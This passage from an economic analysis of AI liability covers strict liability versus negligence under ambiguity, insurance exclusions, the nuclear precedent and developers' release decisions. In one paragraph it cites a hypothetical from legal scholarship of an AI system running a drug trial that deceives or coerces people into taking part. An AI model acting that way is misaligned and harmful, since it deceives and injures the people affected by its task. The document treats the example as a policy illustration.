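A fully liable developer that holds set A spends 4.5 on care, and Teitelbaum and Franzoni would judge that spending differently. Teitelbaum treats the effect of ambiguity on care as a distortion for the law to correct. On this view the developer spends slightly too much, because care and expected harm total 9.05, compared with 9 at care of 4. Franzoni also counts the developer's premium, which brings the total to 9.56. Reducing care to 4 would then raise the total to 9.63, because the premium would rise by more than care and expected harm would fall.

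These differences are tiny, but the two approaches disagree more seriously about negligence. Teitelbaum favours it because a clear standard keeps the injurer's uncertainty from affecting how much care it takes. In Franzoni's model, a developer that meets the standard shifts the uncertainty to the victims, whose combined premium may be larger or smaller than the developer's. Teitelbaum avoids this only by assuming that victims and courts have no such uncertainty, which is hard to believe in the case of AI.

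Franzoni assumes that each side's estimates are right on average. This is reasonable for a chemical scientists have studied for years, but nobody could check it for a kind of failure with no recorded cases.

It also matters whose worry the law takes into account. A company's ambiguity premium ultimately falls on its shareholders, who can spread their money over hundreds of companies. If they do, their premium on an ordinary AI accident should be close to zero, and an executive who acts as if it were large is making something like Teitelbaum's mistake. But diversification would not protect shareholders from an accident that brought down the whole stock market.

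### When the two sides disagree

People often disagree about the average too. Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, assumes no ambiguity aversion and gives each side its own single estimate. Both estimates fit the evidence, which may stay inconclusive for a long time. He cites a calculation that it might take hundreds of years of driving to show that self-driving cars are safe.

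The level of care then depends on the injurer's beliefs under strict liability, since the injurer decides how much to spend, but under negligence it should depend on the beliefs of the victims, who bear whatever harm remains. Suppose the developer accepts the lower estimate in set A, 0.5/(1 + c), and the victims accept the higher one, 1.5/(1 + c). Under strict liability, the developer spends 2.54 on care and expects to pay damages of 3.54, while the victims expect full compensation, so the two sides together expect costs of about 6.1. Under negligence, the standard would require spending 5.12 on care and the victims would expect uncompensated harm of 6.12, for a total of about 11.2. Strict liability looks cheaper to them because the side that thinks an accident less likely bears the loss. If the developer were the more worried side, negligence would look cheaper for the same reason.

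When victims are more worried than the developer, Franzoni recommends damages that exceed the harm. If the court doubled damages to 50, the developer would spend 4 and expect to pay 5, while the victims would expect to gain 7.5 from the extra compensation. Their combined expected cost would be only 1.5. In this example, the higher the damages, the lower that cost would be.

Most of that improvement is a bet, and one side will lose it. Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed in 2014 that such a trade should count as an improvement only if both sides would also gain under some single shared belief. Franzoni shows that a move from strict liability to negligence passes this test when the victims are less worried than the injurer. Even if the victims are right, the injurer gains because care will follow the correct estimate. The opposite move, to strict liability, is harder to justify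 and fails the test if it leads to very heavy spending on precautions.

The argument works best for customers, who can receive a lower price in exchange for bearing a risk, while bystanders receive nothing. It would also have an odd result for AI when a company's staff fear a catastrophe that the public considers unlikely. The company would face negligence, with a low standard of care based on the public's lack of concern. Franzoni excludes cases in which one side has better evidence, but a developer that has tested its own model usually has better evidence than the public.

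### When the developer cannot pay

A developer that can pay for only part of the harm leaves the victims to bear the rest. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed that such an injurer generally takes too little care under strict liability, because it considers only what it can lose. An ambiguity-neutral developer that can pay 16.7 of the harm of 25 minimises c + 16.7/(1 + c) and spends about 3.1 on care, instead of the 4 it would spend if it could pay in full.

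Pessimism can make up the difference. With set A, a maxmin developer acts as if the probability were 1.5/(1 + c). Multiplying that by 16.7 gives 25/(1 + c), so it spends exactly 4. The two departures from the standard theory cancel out only by luck, since a maxmin developer with set B and the same assets would spend 1.9.

Pessimism about the size of the harm also doesn't help once the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. If the harm were $2.5 billion, efficient care would be 49. The developer would still lose only 16.7, so it would still spend 3.1, or 4 if it were a pessimist with set A. Disaster scenarios that changed only the size of the loss would not lead it to spend more. A pandemic that killed a million people would cost over $10 trillion at the values US agencies put on a life, which is more than any AI developer could pay.

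Negligence works better than strict liability when a developer can't pay for all the harm it might cause, as Shavell also found. In the example, a developer that can pay at least $6.25 million, a quarter of the harm, will still meet a standard of $4 million, because it becomes liable if it spends less. If the harm is $2.5 billion, though, the developer would have to be able to pay $625 million to have the same reason to spend $49 million on care.

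### Punitive damages for near misses

No court can collect damages after the worst catastrophes, so the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed collecting them after smaller accidents. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends strict liability for dangerous AI, with punitive damages when an accident could have been far worse. In one of his examples, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. The participants fall ill and sue. The same system might have done much more harm in another job, so the company would pay punitive damages for that risk in addition to compensating the participants.

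Suppose, for illustration, that for every 2,000 accidents costing $25 million each, there is one catastrophe costing $100 billion, which the developer could never pay. The court can add $50 million ($100 billion/2,000) to the damages for each smaller accident. The developer then faces damages of $75 million per accident and spends $7.7 million on care, which is the efficient amount when both kinds of harm are counted.

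The court needs to know the ratio of accidents to catastrophes, and it can only ask experts if the catastrophe has never happened. If their estimates ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 200, the punitive damages would range from 5 to 500 and the developer's care from 4.5 to 21.9. Weil's proposal solves the problem of collecting the money, but the court still has to resolve the ambiguity.

It also assumes that the same precautions prevent both kinds of accident. If they don't, the developer will spend 7.7 on preventing small accidents that justify spending only 4, and the catastrophe will be as likely as before. Weil proposes awarding more in cases where a precaution against the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger danger. This is sensible, but it requires the court to estimate yet another unknown quantity.

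American law would also have to change. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, which would rule out 500 on top of 25. In 2007 it held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, so it would be even harder to justify punishing one for a catastrophe that never happened. A company that expected to pay 75 for an accident costing 25 would also have a strong reason to settle quietly before anyone asked what the accident revealed.

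None of this helps if the catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first. But unlike ordinary liability, the proposal gives a developer a reason to worry about losses beyond its assets.

### Why insurers charge for ambiguity

Insurers usually handle uncertainty by selling more policies, which averages out luck. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each paying $25 million after an accident. If every policy has a known 20% chance of a claim and the accidents are independent, the insurer expects to pay $5 billion and will probably come within about $300 million of that. If the chance is instead either 10% or 30% for every policy, and the insurer doesn't know which, it will pay about $2.5 billion or about $7.5 billion. Selling another thousand policies would double both figures, so it wouldn't average out a mistake about the chance that all the policies share.

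AI risks are harder to insure because many companies use the same few models, so one fault could cause accidents at all of them in the same week. An insurer then has to hold enough capital to cover those accidents together and pass the cost of holding it on to its customers.

Competition is another reason for insurers to charge more. If one insurer believes the probability of a loss of 25 is 10% and another believes it is 30%, they might quote 2.5 and 7.5. The customer takes the cheaper offer, and if the true probability is 20%, the winner loses 2.5 on average. This is called the winner's curse, and Trout (2024) suggests in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that insurers add a margin for uncertainty to avoid it. In experiments, professional underwriters also quote higher premiums when a probability is ambiguous.

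An insurance market exists only if someone will pay the higher price. A developer that averages its estimates would value the liability at 5, but an insurer with the smooth preferences used earlier would want at least 5.6 to cover it, so they would not agree on a price. A developer that could pay only 10 after an accident would offer even less, because without insurance it expects to lose 0.2 × 10 = 2, and bankruptcy protects it from the rest.

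Lawmakers could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell showed that this helps only if the insurer can observe care. If the premium falls from 8.3 to 6.25 to 5 as the developer raises its spending on care from 2 to 3 to 4, the developer will spend 4 even if it has almost nothing to lose in court. But if the premium is the same regardless of care, the developer will spend nothing on care, which is worse than having no insurance, because an uninsured developer that could lose 10 of its own money would spend 2.2.

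### Cover for AI in 2026

Until recently, most business insurance did not mention AI, and customers could assume that a policy covering property damage would still apply when an AI system caused the damage. Insurers in the United States have begun to exclude AI. ISO, which drafts standard policy wording, offers three exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026) explains in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that the broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies. Another removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products, which is closer to the cover an AI developer would need.

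Insurers must usually ask state regulators before using such wording, and a lawyer who follows these filings told Jergler that they were becoming more common. Insurers don't necessarily use the wording they file, however, and nobody may know how widely they are applying the exclusions until policies come up for renewal. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries that the retreat will hold back AI, and proposes four policies to help the United States develop a robust market for AI insurance.

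Insurers had not agreed on how to treat AI by the autumn. Most of their policies still had no terms on AI in September (Rosanes 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*), which leaves claims open to dispute. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, finds that insurers who do address AI exclude it more often than they explicitly cover it. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing AI into their main commercial policies, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions. Most companies have not bought a separate AI policy either, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to underwriters (cited in Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

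Insurers are withdrawing before they have paid many claims, so they are probably reacting to ambiguity, to the danger of many claims at once, or to both, rather than to past losses. In October, John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" and a need to understand how AI risks add up across customers, as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Marsh, which earns its money by arranging cover, opposes broad exclusions. But its executives fairly point out that AI is starting to contribute to so many ordinary accidents that nobody will be able to separate out its role.

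The largest developers have a different problem, which is that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover. Anthropic warned of this in its filing for a stock market listing, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Insurance had not fully paid for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a loss of known size that involved no deaths. Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, adds that there may be no single insurer with the capacity to cover such an incident. Companies have legal reasons to list every danger in these filings, so the warning is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence that the victims or the government would pay for whatever the company's insurance and assets could not cover.

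When insurers withdraw, developers don't necessarily take less care. An uninsured developer with substantial assets has a strong reason to protect them. The bigger losses are compensation for victims and inspections by insurers with their own money at stake.

### The nuclear precedent

Insurers faced the same difficulty with nuclear power in the 1950s, when they had no accident record to work from and the worst case was enormous. The US Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires reactor operators to carry insurance and limits their liability. Operators now buy about $500 million of private cover per site. If an accident causes more damage than that, all operators must contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion.

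Trout wants a similar system for AI developers, covering events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Developers would be strictly liable up to a cap and would have to insure that liability. Only they would be liable, so that insurers would not have to cover the same accident for several companies in the supply chain.

The proposal is particularly attractive when probabilities are unknown. Trout argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that underestimate the danger most, since they spend less on safety and release sooner. Under a compulsory premium, developers don't have to rely on their own guesses about the danger. To decide how much care to take, a developer needs to know only how much another precaution would lower its premium, and the insurer has to estimate the probability of harm.

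An insurer must still work out what each precaution is worth without a record of accidents. Nuclear insurers do this by modelling how a reactor could fail and sending specialist engineers to inspect it. American insurers pool their capacity to provide this cover, so they don't lose customers to a laxer rival and can share what they learn. Reactor operators also inspect each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In one case, after its warnings went unheeded, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

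Much of this may not carry over to AI. A reactor stays in one place for decades and fails in ways that physicists can largely describe, whereas an AI developer may replace its model several times a year. The nuclear record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because no American accident has come near the cap. The worst, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at over 20 trillion yen (well over $100 billion), many times the American limit.

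Trout expects that raising a cap above about $200 billion would add little care, because companies would do less business instead of making it safer. There is no evidence for that figure. In the running example, care keeps rising with the amount at stake, but more and more slowly. Quadrupling the amount from 25 to 100 raises care only from 4 to 9.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, a companion paper by Trout, proposes that the government indemnify developers for losses that no insurer could cover, in exchange for a fee that reflects the danger each developer creates. Officials would set the fee by surveying experts, using a scoring method meant to reward honest answers. This improves on punitive damages in one respect, because the developer pays before any accident. But honest experts can disagree by a factor of a hundred, and someone would have to decide whether to base the fee on their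 average or their highest estimate of the danger.

### Passing liability along the supply chain

The party that is legally liable may not be the one that ends up paying. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for a chatbot. Both the provider and the agencies can spend money to make the chatbot safer. The agencies pay for its accidents, and each bargains with the provider over the price of access.

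If a regulator shifts part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and safety spending and everyone's profits stay the same. The agencies were already willing to pay more for a safer model, so the provider had some reason to invest in safety before it was liable for anything. It may still invest too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the benefit.

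Adding new liability, rather than dividing existing liability differently, can raise or lower safety spending. It makes each avoidable accident more expensive, which encourages investment, but it also adds costs that safety work cannot remove, which shrink the business and reduce the incentive to invest. In Tsoy's formula, investment depends on the product of avoidable accident costs and the profit margin before those costs. If new liability raised the first by 10% and cut the second by 10%, the product would be 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 times its original value, and investment would fall slightly.

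Tsoy leaves out catastrophes and assumes that companies know how safety spending affects accidents and care only about expected profit. Under ambiguity, how the companies split liability should matter again. By Franzoni's reasoning, moving liability from a small agency that fears it to a large provider that minds it less would lower the total cost, even if the fee rose. Moving liability to the agency could also reduce what victims receive, because an agency with few assets can accept liability that it could never pay.

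Contracts can reverse the way the law divides losses. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. Businesses whose own insurers exclude AI have good reason to demand such promises. But after a catastrophe, many customers might claim at once, and the promise is worth only what the provider can pay.

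## How does ambiguity affect whether and when a model is released?

So far, the developer in the running example has released its model and decided only how much care to take. It could also have withheld the model, delayed it or offered it to fewer customers. Economists call how much of a risky activity someone does the activity level, and they treat it separately from care because even a careful driver causes more accidents by driving further.

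Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that liability rules which produce the same care can produce very different activity levels. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care pays for no accidents, so he may drive even when the expected harm to pedestrians is greater than his enjoyment. Under strict liability he pays for every accident, so he drives only when the trip is worth more to him than the expected harm. Likewise, if careful taxi firms don't pay for the pedestrians they injure, their fares are too low and people take too many taxis.

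### The release threshold

In the running example, which uses invented figures, efficient care costs $4 million and leaves $5 million in expected harm, so a release is worthwhile on average only if it brings in more than $9 million. A strictly liable developer that averages its estimates uses the same threshold. Under negligence, a developer that meets the standard pays only for care, so it releases any model that brings in more than $4 million. A release that brings in $5 million would earn the developer $1 million and cost the victims an expected $5 million.

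Ambiguity about the danger doesn't change the negligence threshold. A developer that fears a 90% chance of harm no matter how much it spends on precautions still owes no damages once it has met the standard, so it will release a model worth 4.5. Negligence reliably gets developers to take care because they can ignore their doubts about the danger, but when they decide whether to release a model, those doubts may be the best reason to hold back.

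Under strict liability, ambiguity aversion raises the threshold for release even when it lowers care. A maxmin developer with set A, where the size of the danger is unknown, has a threshold of about 11.25. With set B, where the reach of precautions is unknown, it spends only 2.54 on care, but its threshold is 11.07 because its worst estimate includes a danger that it can't remove and would have to pay for.

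So negligence allows some releases that cost more than they bring in, and strict liability can block some that would bring in more than they cost. To compare these mistakes, suppose that the amounts different models would bring in are spread evenly between 0 and 20, and that the true probability of harm is 1/(1 + c). In the last column below, an unreleased model counts as a gain of zero.

| Rule and developer | Care | Releases if worth more than | Average gain to society per model |
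|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, averages its estimates | 4 | 9 | 3.0 |
| Strict liability, maxmin with set A | 5.12 | 11.25 | 2.8 |
| Strict liability, maxmin with set B | 2.54 | 11.07 | 2.6 |
| Strict liability, thinks the danger half as great | 2.54 | 6.07 | 2.4 |
| Strict liability, maxmin, fears 90% whatever it spends | 0.11 | 22.6 | 0 |
| Negligence, standard of 4, any of these developers | 4 | 4 | 2.4 |

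Moderate pessimism does less damage here than the low threshold under negligence, because the releases it blocked were only slightly worthwhile. This does not hold for extreme pessimism, under which the developer releases nothing. If most models brought in about 10, negligence would do better, because the maxmin developers would block nearly all of them.

A court could partly make up for the low threshold by demanding more care. Shavell found that the best due care standard under negligence is usually higher than the efficient level of care, because a higher standard makes excessive activity safer and less attractive. In this example the best standard is about 4.9, which raises the average gain only from 2.4 to 2.5. A court could also rule that releasing the model at all was negligent, but it would then have to estimate the benefits as well as the danger.

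Customers may correct the release threshold through the price they are willing to pay. If they bear an expected harm of 5 and know it, they will pay 5 less for the model, and the developer will again need a model worth 9 before it releases. If they believe the harm is half as great, the threshold falls to 6.5. Maxmin customers with set A would want 7.5 off the price, which raises the threshold to 11.5. A negligence rule can therefore work well for a company that buys an agent and understands what the agent may delete. People who never bought the model cannot correct the threshold this way because they do not negotiate its price.

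### Unknown benefits

The developer may know as little about what a model will earn as about the harm it will do. The release decision then depends partly on whether earnings and harm are connected. If a powerful model is both more profitable and more dangerous, the developer might expect to earn 8 under the lower estimate in set A and 16 under the higher one. A maxmin developer would release the model, because it can be sure of gaining at least 1.9 by spending 2.54 on care.

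The developer chooses that level of care because its worst case is a harmless model that nobody wants, so it takes fewer precautions than it would need if the model turned out to be powerful. If it thought that a dangerous model might also earn only 8, its worst case would be a loss of 3.25 and it would not release the model, even though the average earnings and average danger are the same in both cases.

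Withholding a model can also cause harm of unknown size. Suppose a model's only benefit is that it helps companies fix flaws in their software, and that without it attackers will cause losses of between 0 and 15. Someone who averages compares an expected loss of 7.5 from withholding the model with 9 from releasing it, and withholds it. Someone who uses maxmin with set A compares a worst-case loss of 15 from withholding with 11.25 from releasing, and releases it. Maxmin does not inherently favor withholding, although people often associate worst-case reasoning with delay. Liability does favor withholding, because a developer pays for harm that its model causes and generally owes nothing to people whom an unreleased model would have protected.

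### When a rival may release first

A developer has less reason to delay a release when a rival might release first. Suppose a model is worth 12 to a strictly liable developer that averages the estimates in set A. The developer expects to gain 3 if it releases now, and 3.34 if it first runs a test that reveals which estimate is right, because it can then adjust its care to the danger. But if a rival releases during the test, the model will be worth only 6 and no longer worth releasing. A chance of about one in ten that this happens is enough to make the developer skip the test.

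If the developer doesn't know how close its rival is, ambiguity aversion makes it more likely to skip the test, because caution about the rival favours release even though caution about the danger favours waiting. Tobias Hellmann and Jacco Thijssen studied a related conflict in *Fear of the Market or Fear of the Competitor?* (2018) and found that for a maxmin firm that invests first, the worst case can be a booming market, because a boom brings in the competitor sooner.

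*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which the winner's safety level determines whether there is a disaster. In the model, the danger increases as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut safety to catch up, while a team that knows nothing about its position has less to gain from a small cut. Ambiguity about rivals can therefore either hasten a release or reduce the pressure to cut corners, depending on what the developer imagines about them.

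Trout argues that developers who underestimate the danger tend to release first. If so, their more cautious rivals may say that the harm will happen anyway and that their own releases add little to it. This is sometimes true, and a careful company may even displace a careless one. But it is also convenient for a company to believe, and strict liability rightly does not reduce what the company owes because a competitor might have caused the harm instead.

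### Waiting as an option

A firm that can invest now or later holds something like a financial option. If it waits, it can invest after good news and avoid a loss after bad news. When probabilities are known, more risk makes the option more valuable and encourages waiting. Economists who studied ambiguity instead of risk initially reached conflicting results.

Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, considered a firm that must build a factory to use its patent. To use numbers that are not from the paper, suppose the factory costs 10 and would earn 4 this year, then 16 next year in a boom or 4 in a slump. If a boom and a slump are equally likely, next year's expected earnings are 10, so building now yields an expected 4 + 10 − 10 = 4, ignoring interest. Waiting a year and building only in a boom yields an expected (16 − 10) / 2 = 3, so the firm builds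 now.

If the firm instead thinks that the chance of a boom is somewhere between 25% and 75%, and uses maxmin, building now is worth 1 and waiting is worth 1.5, so it waits. More risk would also have made it wait, but by raising the value of the patent. If next year's earnings were 20 or nothing, with known even odds, waiting would be worth 5, more than the patent was worth before. Ambiguity lowers the value of the patent, but it encourages delay because it lowers the value of building now even more.

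Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, gave an example in which ambiguity hastens an investment. A project that costs 145 is now worth 150. Next period it will be worth either 225, for a profit of 80, or 75, in which case the investor won't invest. The investor values a dollar received next period at 20 cents today. If the two outcomes are equally likely, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 80 = 8 and investing now is worth 5, so the investor waits. If the chance of a rise might be as low as a quarter and the investor judges by the worst case, waiting is worth 4, so the investor invests now.

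They explain that in the second example, investing replaces an uncertain future with a fixed gain, so an ambiguity-averse investor does it sooner. The factory owner still faces the unknown market after building, so waiting offers better protection. When ambiguity affects both investing and waiting, the timing depends on which option's value it reduces more.

Neither model is about AI, but they suggest that the liability rule could affect when an ambiguity-averse developer releases, as well as whether it does. Under strict liability, release exposes the developer to liability for unknown harm, so it resembles the factory and tends to come later. Under negligence, a developer that has met the standard of care is not liable for that harm. Its main uncertainties may then be what its rivals will do and whether buyers will still want the model next year, which are reasons to release sooner. An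 insurer that took over the liability at a fixed price would have a similar effect.

Miao and Wang also applied their model to a firm deciding whether to leave an industry, which is comparable to a developer deciding whether to withdraw an AI model. Ambiguity about future profits makes the firm leave sooner, while ambiguity about what it could earn elsewhere makes it stay longer. A developer might therefore keep selling an AI model it has begun to worry about because it knows even less about the replacement.

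### What is a test worth?

Waiting helps only if the developer learns something in the meantime. Consider a strictly liable developer with set A and a model worth 10. With a perfect test, it would learn which estimate is right. It would release the model after good news, gaining 3.93 after a total cost of 6.07, and withhold it after bad news, since releasing would cost 11.25.

A developer that averages would gain 1 by releasing without the test and expects to gain 1.96 with it, so it would give up as much as 0.96 to run the test. A developer that follows the smooth model with k = 0.2 would give up about 1.13. This second developer would also release without the test, but it places extra value on the chance to avoid a bad release.

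A maxmin developer would pay nothing for the test, because it has already decided against release and, in its worst case, the test would only confirm that decision. This result is extreme, but a very cautious company could plausibly withhold a model that a cheap test might have cleared.

Raising the model's value to 13 changes which developer values the test most. All three developers would release even after bad news, so the test only helps them choose how much care to take. The test is worth 0.34 to the averaging developer, about 0.24 to the smooth developer and still nothing to the maxmin developer. The ambiguity-averse developers already spend nearly or exactly what the higher estimate requires, so most of the saving comes when the danger turns out to be low. Ambiguity aversion makes a test more valuable when it protects the developer from a bad outcome and less valuable when it mainly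 saves money after a good one.

A maxmin developer is sometimes willing to pay for a test. In the earlier example, where the probability of harm is either 1/(1 + c) or 30% regardless of spending, the developer compromises by spending 2.33 on care and faces a worst-case cost of 9.83. If a test showed which estimate was right, the developer would spend either 4 or nothing, and the worst-case cost would fall to 9. It would pay up to 0.83 for the test, because its compromise is wrong under both estimates.

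### When it pays not to know

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed whether liability gives people the right incentive to investigate a danger. Strict liability does so if the injurer is neutral and can pay for the harm, because the injurer then receives the whole benefit of investigating. In the example with a model worth 10, the test is worth 0.96 both to society and to a strictly liable developer that averages.

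Negligence gives a weaker incentive to test if the court sets the standard according to what the developer knew. Without the test, the standard is 4. With it, the standard is 2.54 after good news and 5.12 after bad news, or 3.83 on average, so the developer saves only 0.17 on average. It would release after either result, so it gains nothing from learning that release would be a mistake.

A developer can even lower its expected spending by not testing its model. Suppose it privately thinks that the model is equally likely to be harmless or to have the usual probability of harm, 1/(1 + c). A court that sees no evidence of danger would require no precautions. A test might produce that evidence, and the developer would then have to spend 4. Testing would therefore raise its expected spending by 2, before the cost of the test. A strictly liable developer in the same position would save 1.57 by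 testing.

A court can stop developers from benefiting from ignorance of a risk by treating a failure to test as negligence. It must then decide which tests a reasonable developer would have run. This is hardest for a novel failure mode, because it is hard to know what a test would have found or whether a clean result would have meant anything.

Even a developer that tests its model may not want to share what it learns. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) observes that the laboratories best placed to discover harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop a technology, so they have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully. Negligence liability also discourages sharing, because a safety researcher's email expressing concern may become the victim's best evidence in court. If liability is capped, a developer also gains little from investigating losses above the cap,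 which it would never have to pay.

### Learning from a gradual release

For some harms, the most informative test is to let people use the model. Economists disagree about whether this is a reason to release sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour slow adoption. In their economic model, a new technology raises growth and can spread through every sector, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot stop using it. Society becomes more optimistic the longer it goes without a disaster.

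Their illustration assumes an initial 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If so, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%. The best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster, reaching every sector after about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year, or almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because its greater power would also do more damage if misused.

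This caution does not require ambiguity aversion, or even risk aversion, because the planner knows all the probabilities and maximises expected output. It waits because adoption may be irreversible and it learns more over time. Private firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early, for the same reason that a developer under a negligence rule releases too often.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about harm at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, which he calls "lab learning". In his own two-period model, people discover harm only by adopting AI, and wider adoption makes discovery more likely.

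Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, has a 35% chance of being harmful, and would do damage of 4 if it is. A planner who could learn nothing would reject it, since the expected damage of 1.4 exceeds the benefit. But if adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt AI fully in the first period, then drop it if it proves harmful and keep it otherwise. The expected loss in the first period is 0.4. With the next period's gains discounted by a tenth, the expected gain in the second period is 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, which is larger than the loss.

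If adoption is irreversible, the same planner should not adopt AI at all. Solving Gans's model with these numbers shows that a planner who thinks the chance of harm is 27% should adopt at 45% of full scale, even though the expected damage of 1.08 is still above the benefit. If the planner thinks the chance is 20%, the best scale is 69%. A partial release is then an experiment, and the planner limits its size because it can't be undone.

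Gans's objection is convincing for harms such as deleted files and bad advice. Developers discover these failures through use, and can usually correct or withdraw a model that runs on their own computers. A model whose weights anyone can download is much harder to withdraw. With biological weapons, developers who rely on learning from use could learn of the danger through an attack, and withdrawing the model afterwards would not undo the deaths. Acemoglu and Lensman's caution therefore fits this case better, but delaying release achieves little unless laboratory tests reveal the danger.

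The model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for side effects that appear only after people have used a technology widely for long enough. Two months of heavy use and two years of laboratory study might both miss such an effect. The paper uses the model mainly to design limits on how fast a technology may scale up, but it also shows that a company can keep the option of stopping at a lower level of use by scaling up more slowly than it has to. A staged release preserves that option only if the company pauses long enough between stages to see what has happened.

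### Why companies say they released

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model, under a standard it calls ASL-3. The protections included filters to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required the higher standard for any model it could not show was sufficiently far below a dangerous level of capability.

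Anthropic reported that Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on important tests, so the company "could not rule out the need" for the standard. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company feared the model could help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon. He said that when the company was unsure, it wanted to "bias towards caution".

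OpenAI made a similar decision in July. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treated the agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, though the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI gave the same reason for its safeguards when it released GPT-5.

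Both companies seem to have followed maxmin in choosing safeguards. They chose protections that would suit the model if the worrying estimate of its abilities were right, without waiting to learn how likely that was. But they didn't apply the same reasoning to release. If a company counted the whole $10 trillion cost of a pandemic that killed a million people, and thought the chance of one might be as high as 1% even with safeguards, it would have to count $100 billion as a cost of release, far more than either company earned that year.

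A threshold rule describes the decisions better. The company names a dangerous ability and adds a fixed set of protections if it can't rule out that the model has that ability. It has to judge what the model can do, but it doesn't have to estimate the probability that someone will use the model to cause a disaster. The rule is cautious because the burden is on the company to show that the ability is absent. But once the required protections are in place, the remaining danger may no longer affect whether the company releases the model.

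The companies could have chosen the same safeguards by maximising ordinary expected value. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, protections costing $100 million are worth buying if they lower its probability by more than one in 100,000. Anthropic also wanted to practise using the protections before a later model definitely needed them, which makes sense under any of these decision rules. So the companies' choices don't show whether they were averse to ambiguity. Their choices would be a better test if the safeguards cost more, or if evidence made the danger less credible without ruling it out.

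*Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on weapons risks, praised OpenAI's classification as a model for other developers. That praise is reasonable for the choice of safeguards, but it doesn't settle whether the agent's benefits justified the remaining danger, which the classification was not designed to measure.

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 despite raising its assessment of catastrophic risk due to misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Under maxmin, a wider belief set would raise the assessed risk even if the average estimate stayed the same. But the incidents could also have raised the average, in which case a company using ordinary expected value would have made the same change.

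Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a different approach to release, in which two products that came out in November use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic says these allow it to offer Fable to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

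This arrangement is close to ordinary expected-value reasoning. A vetted laboratory is less likely to misuse the model than an anonymous member of the public, and may gain more from a version that answers difficult biological questions, so release may be worthwhile for one but not the other. The arrangement is also a threshold rule, since an applicant either gets access or doesn't. A developer that strictly followed maxmin would offer Mythos to a laboratory only if the benefits outweighed the harm under the developer's worst estimate of what someone there might do with it.

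## How do managers, firms and insurers behave under ambiguity?

Most of the models so far assume that a developer dislikes ambiguity. Economists have tested this assumption on students, insurers and business managers, but apparently not on AI developers. The results support it better for insurers than for students or managers.

### An experiment on the two liability rules

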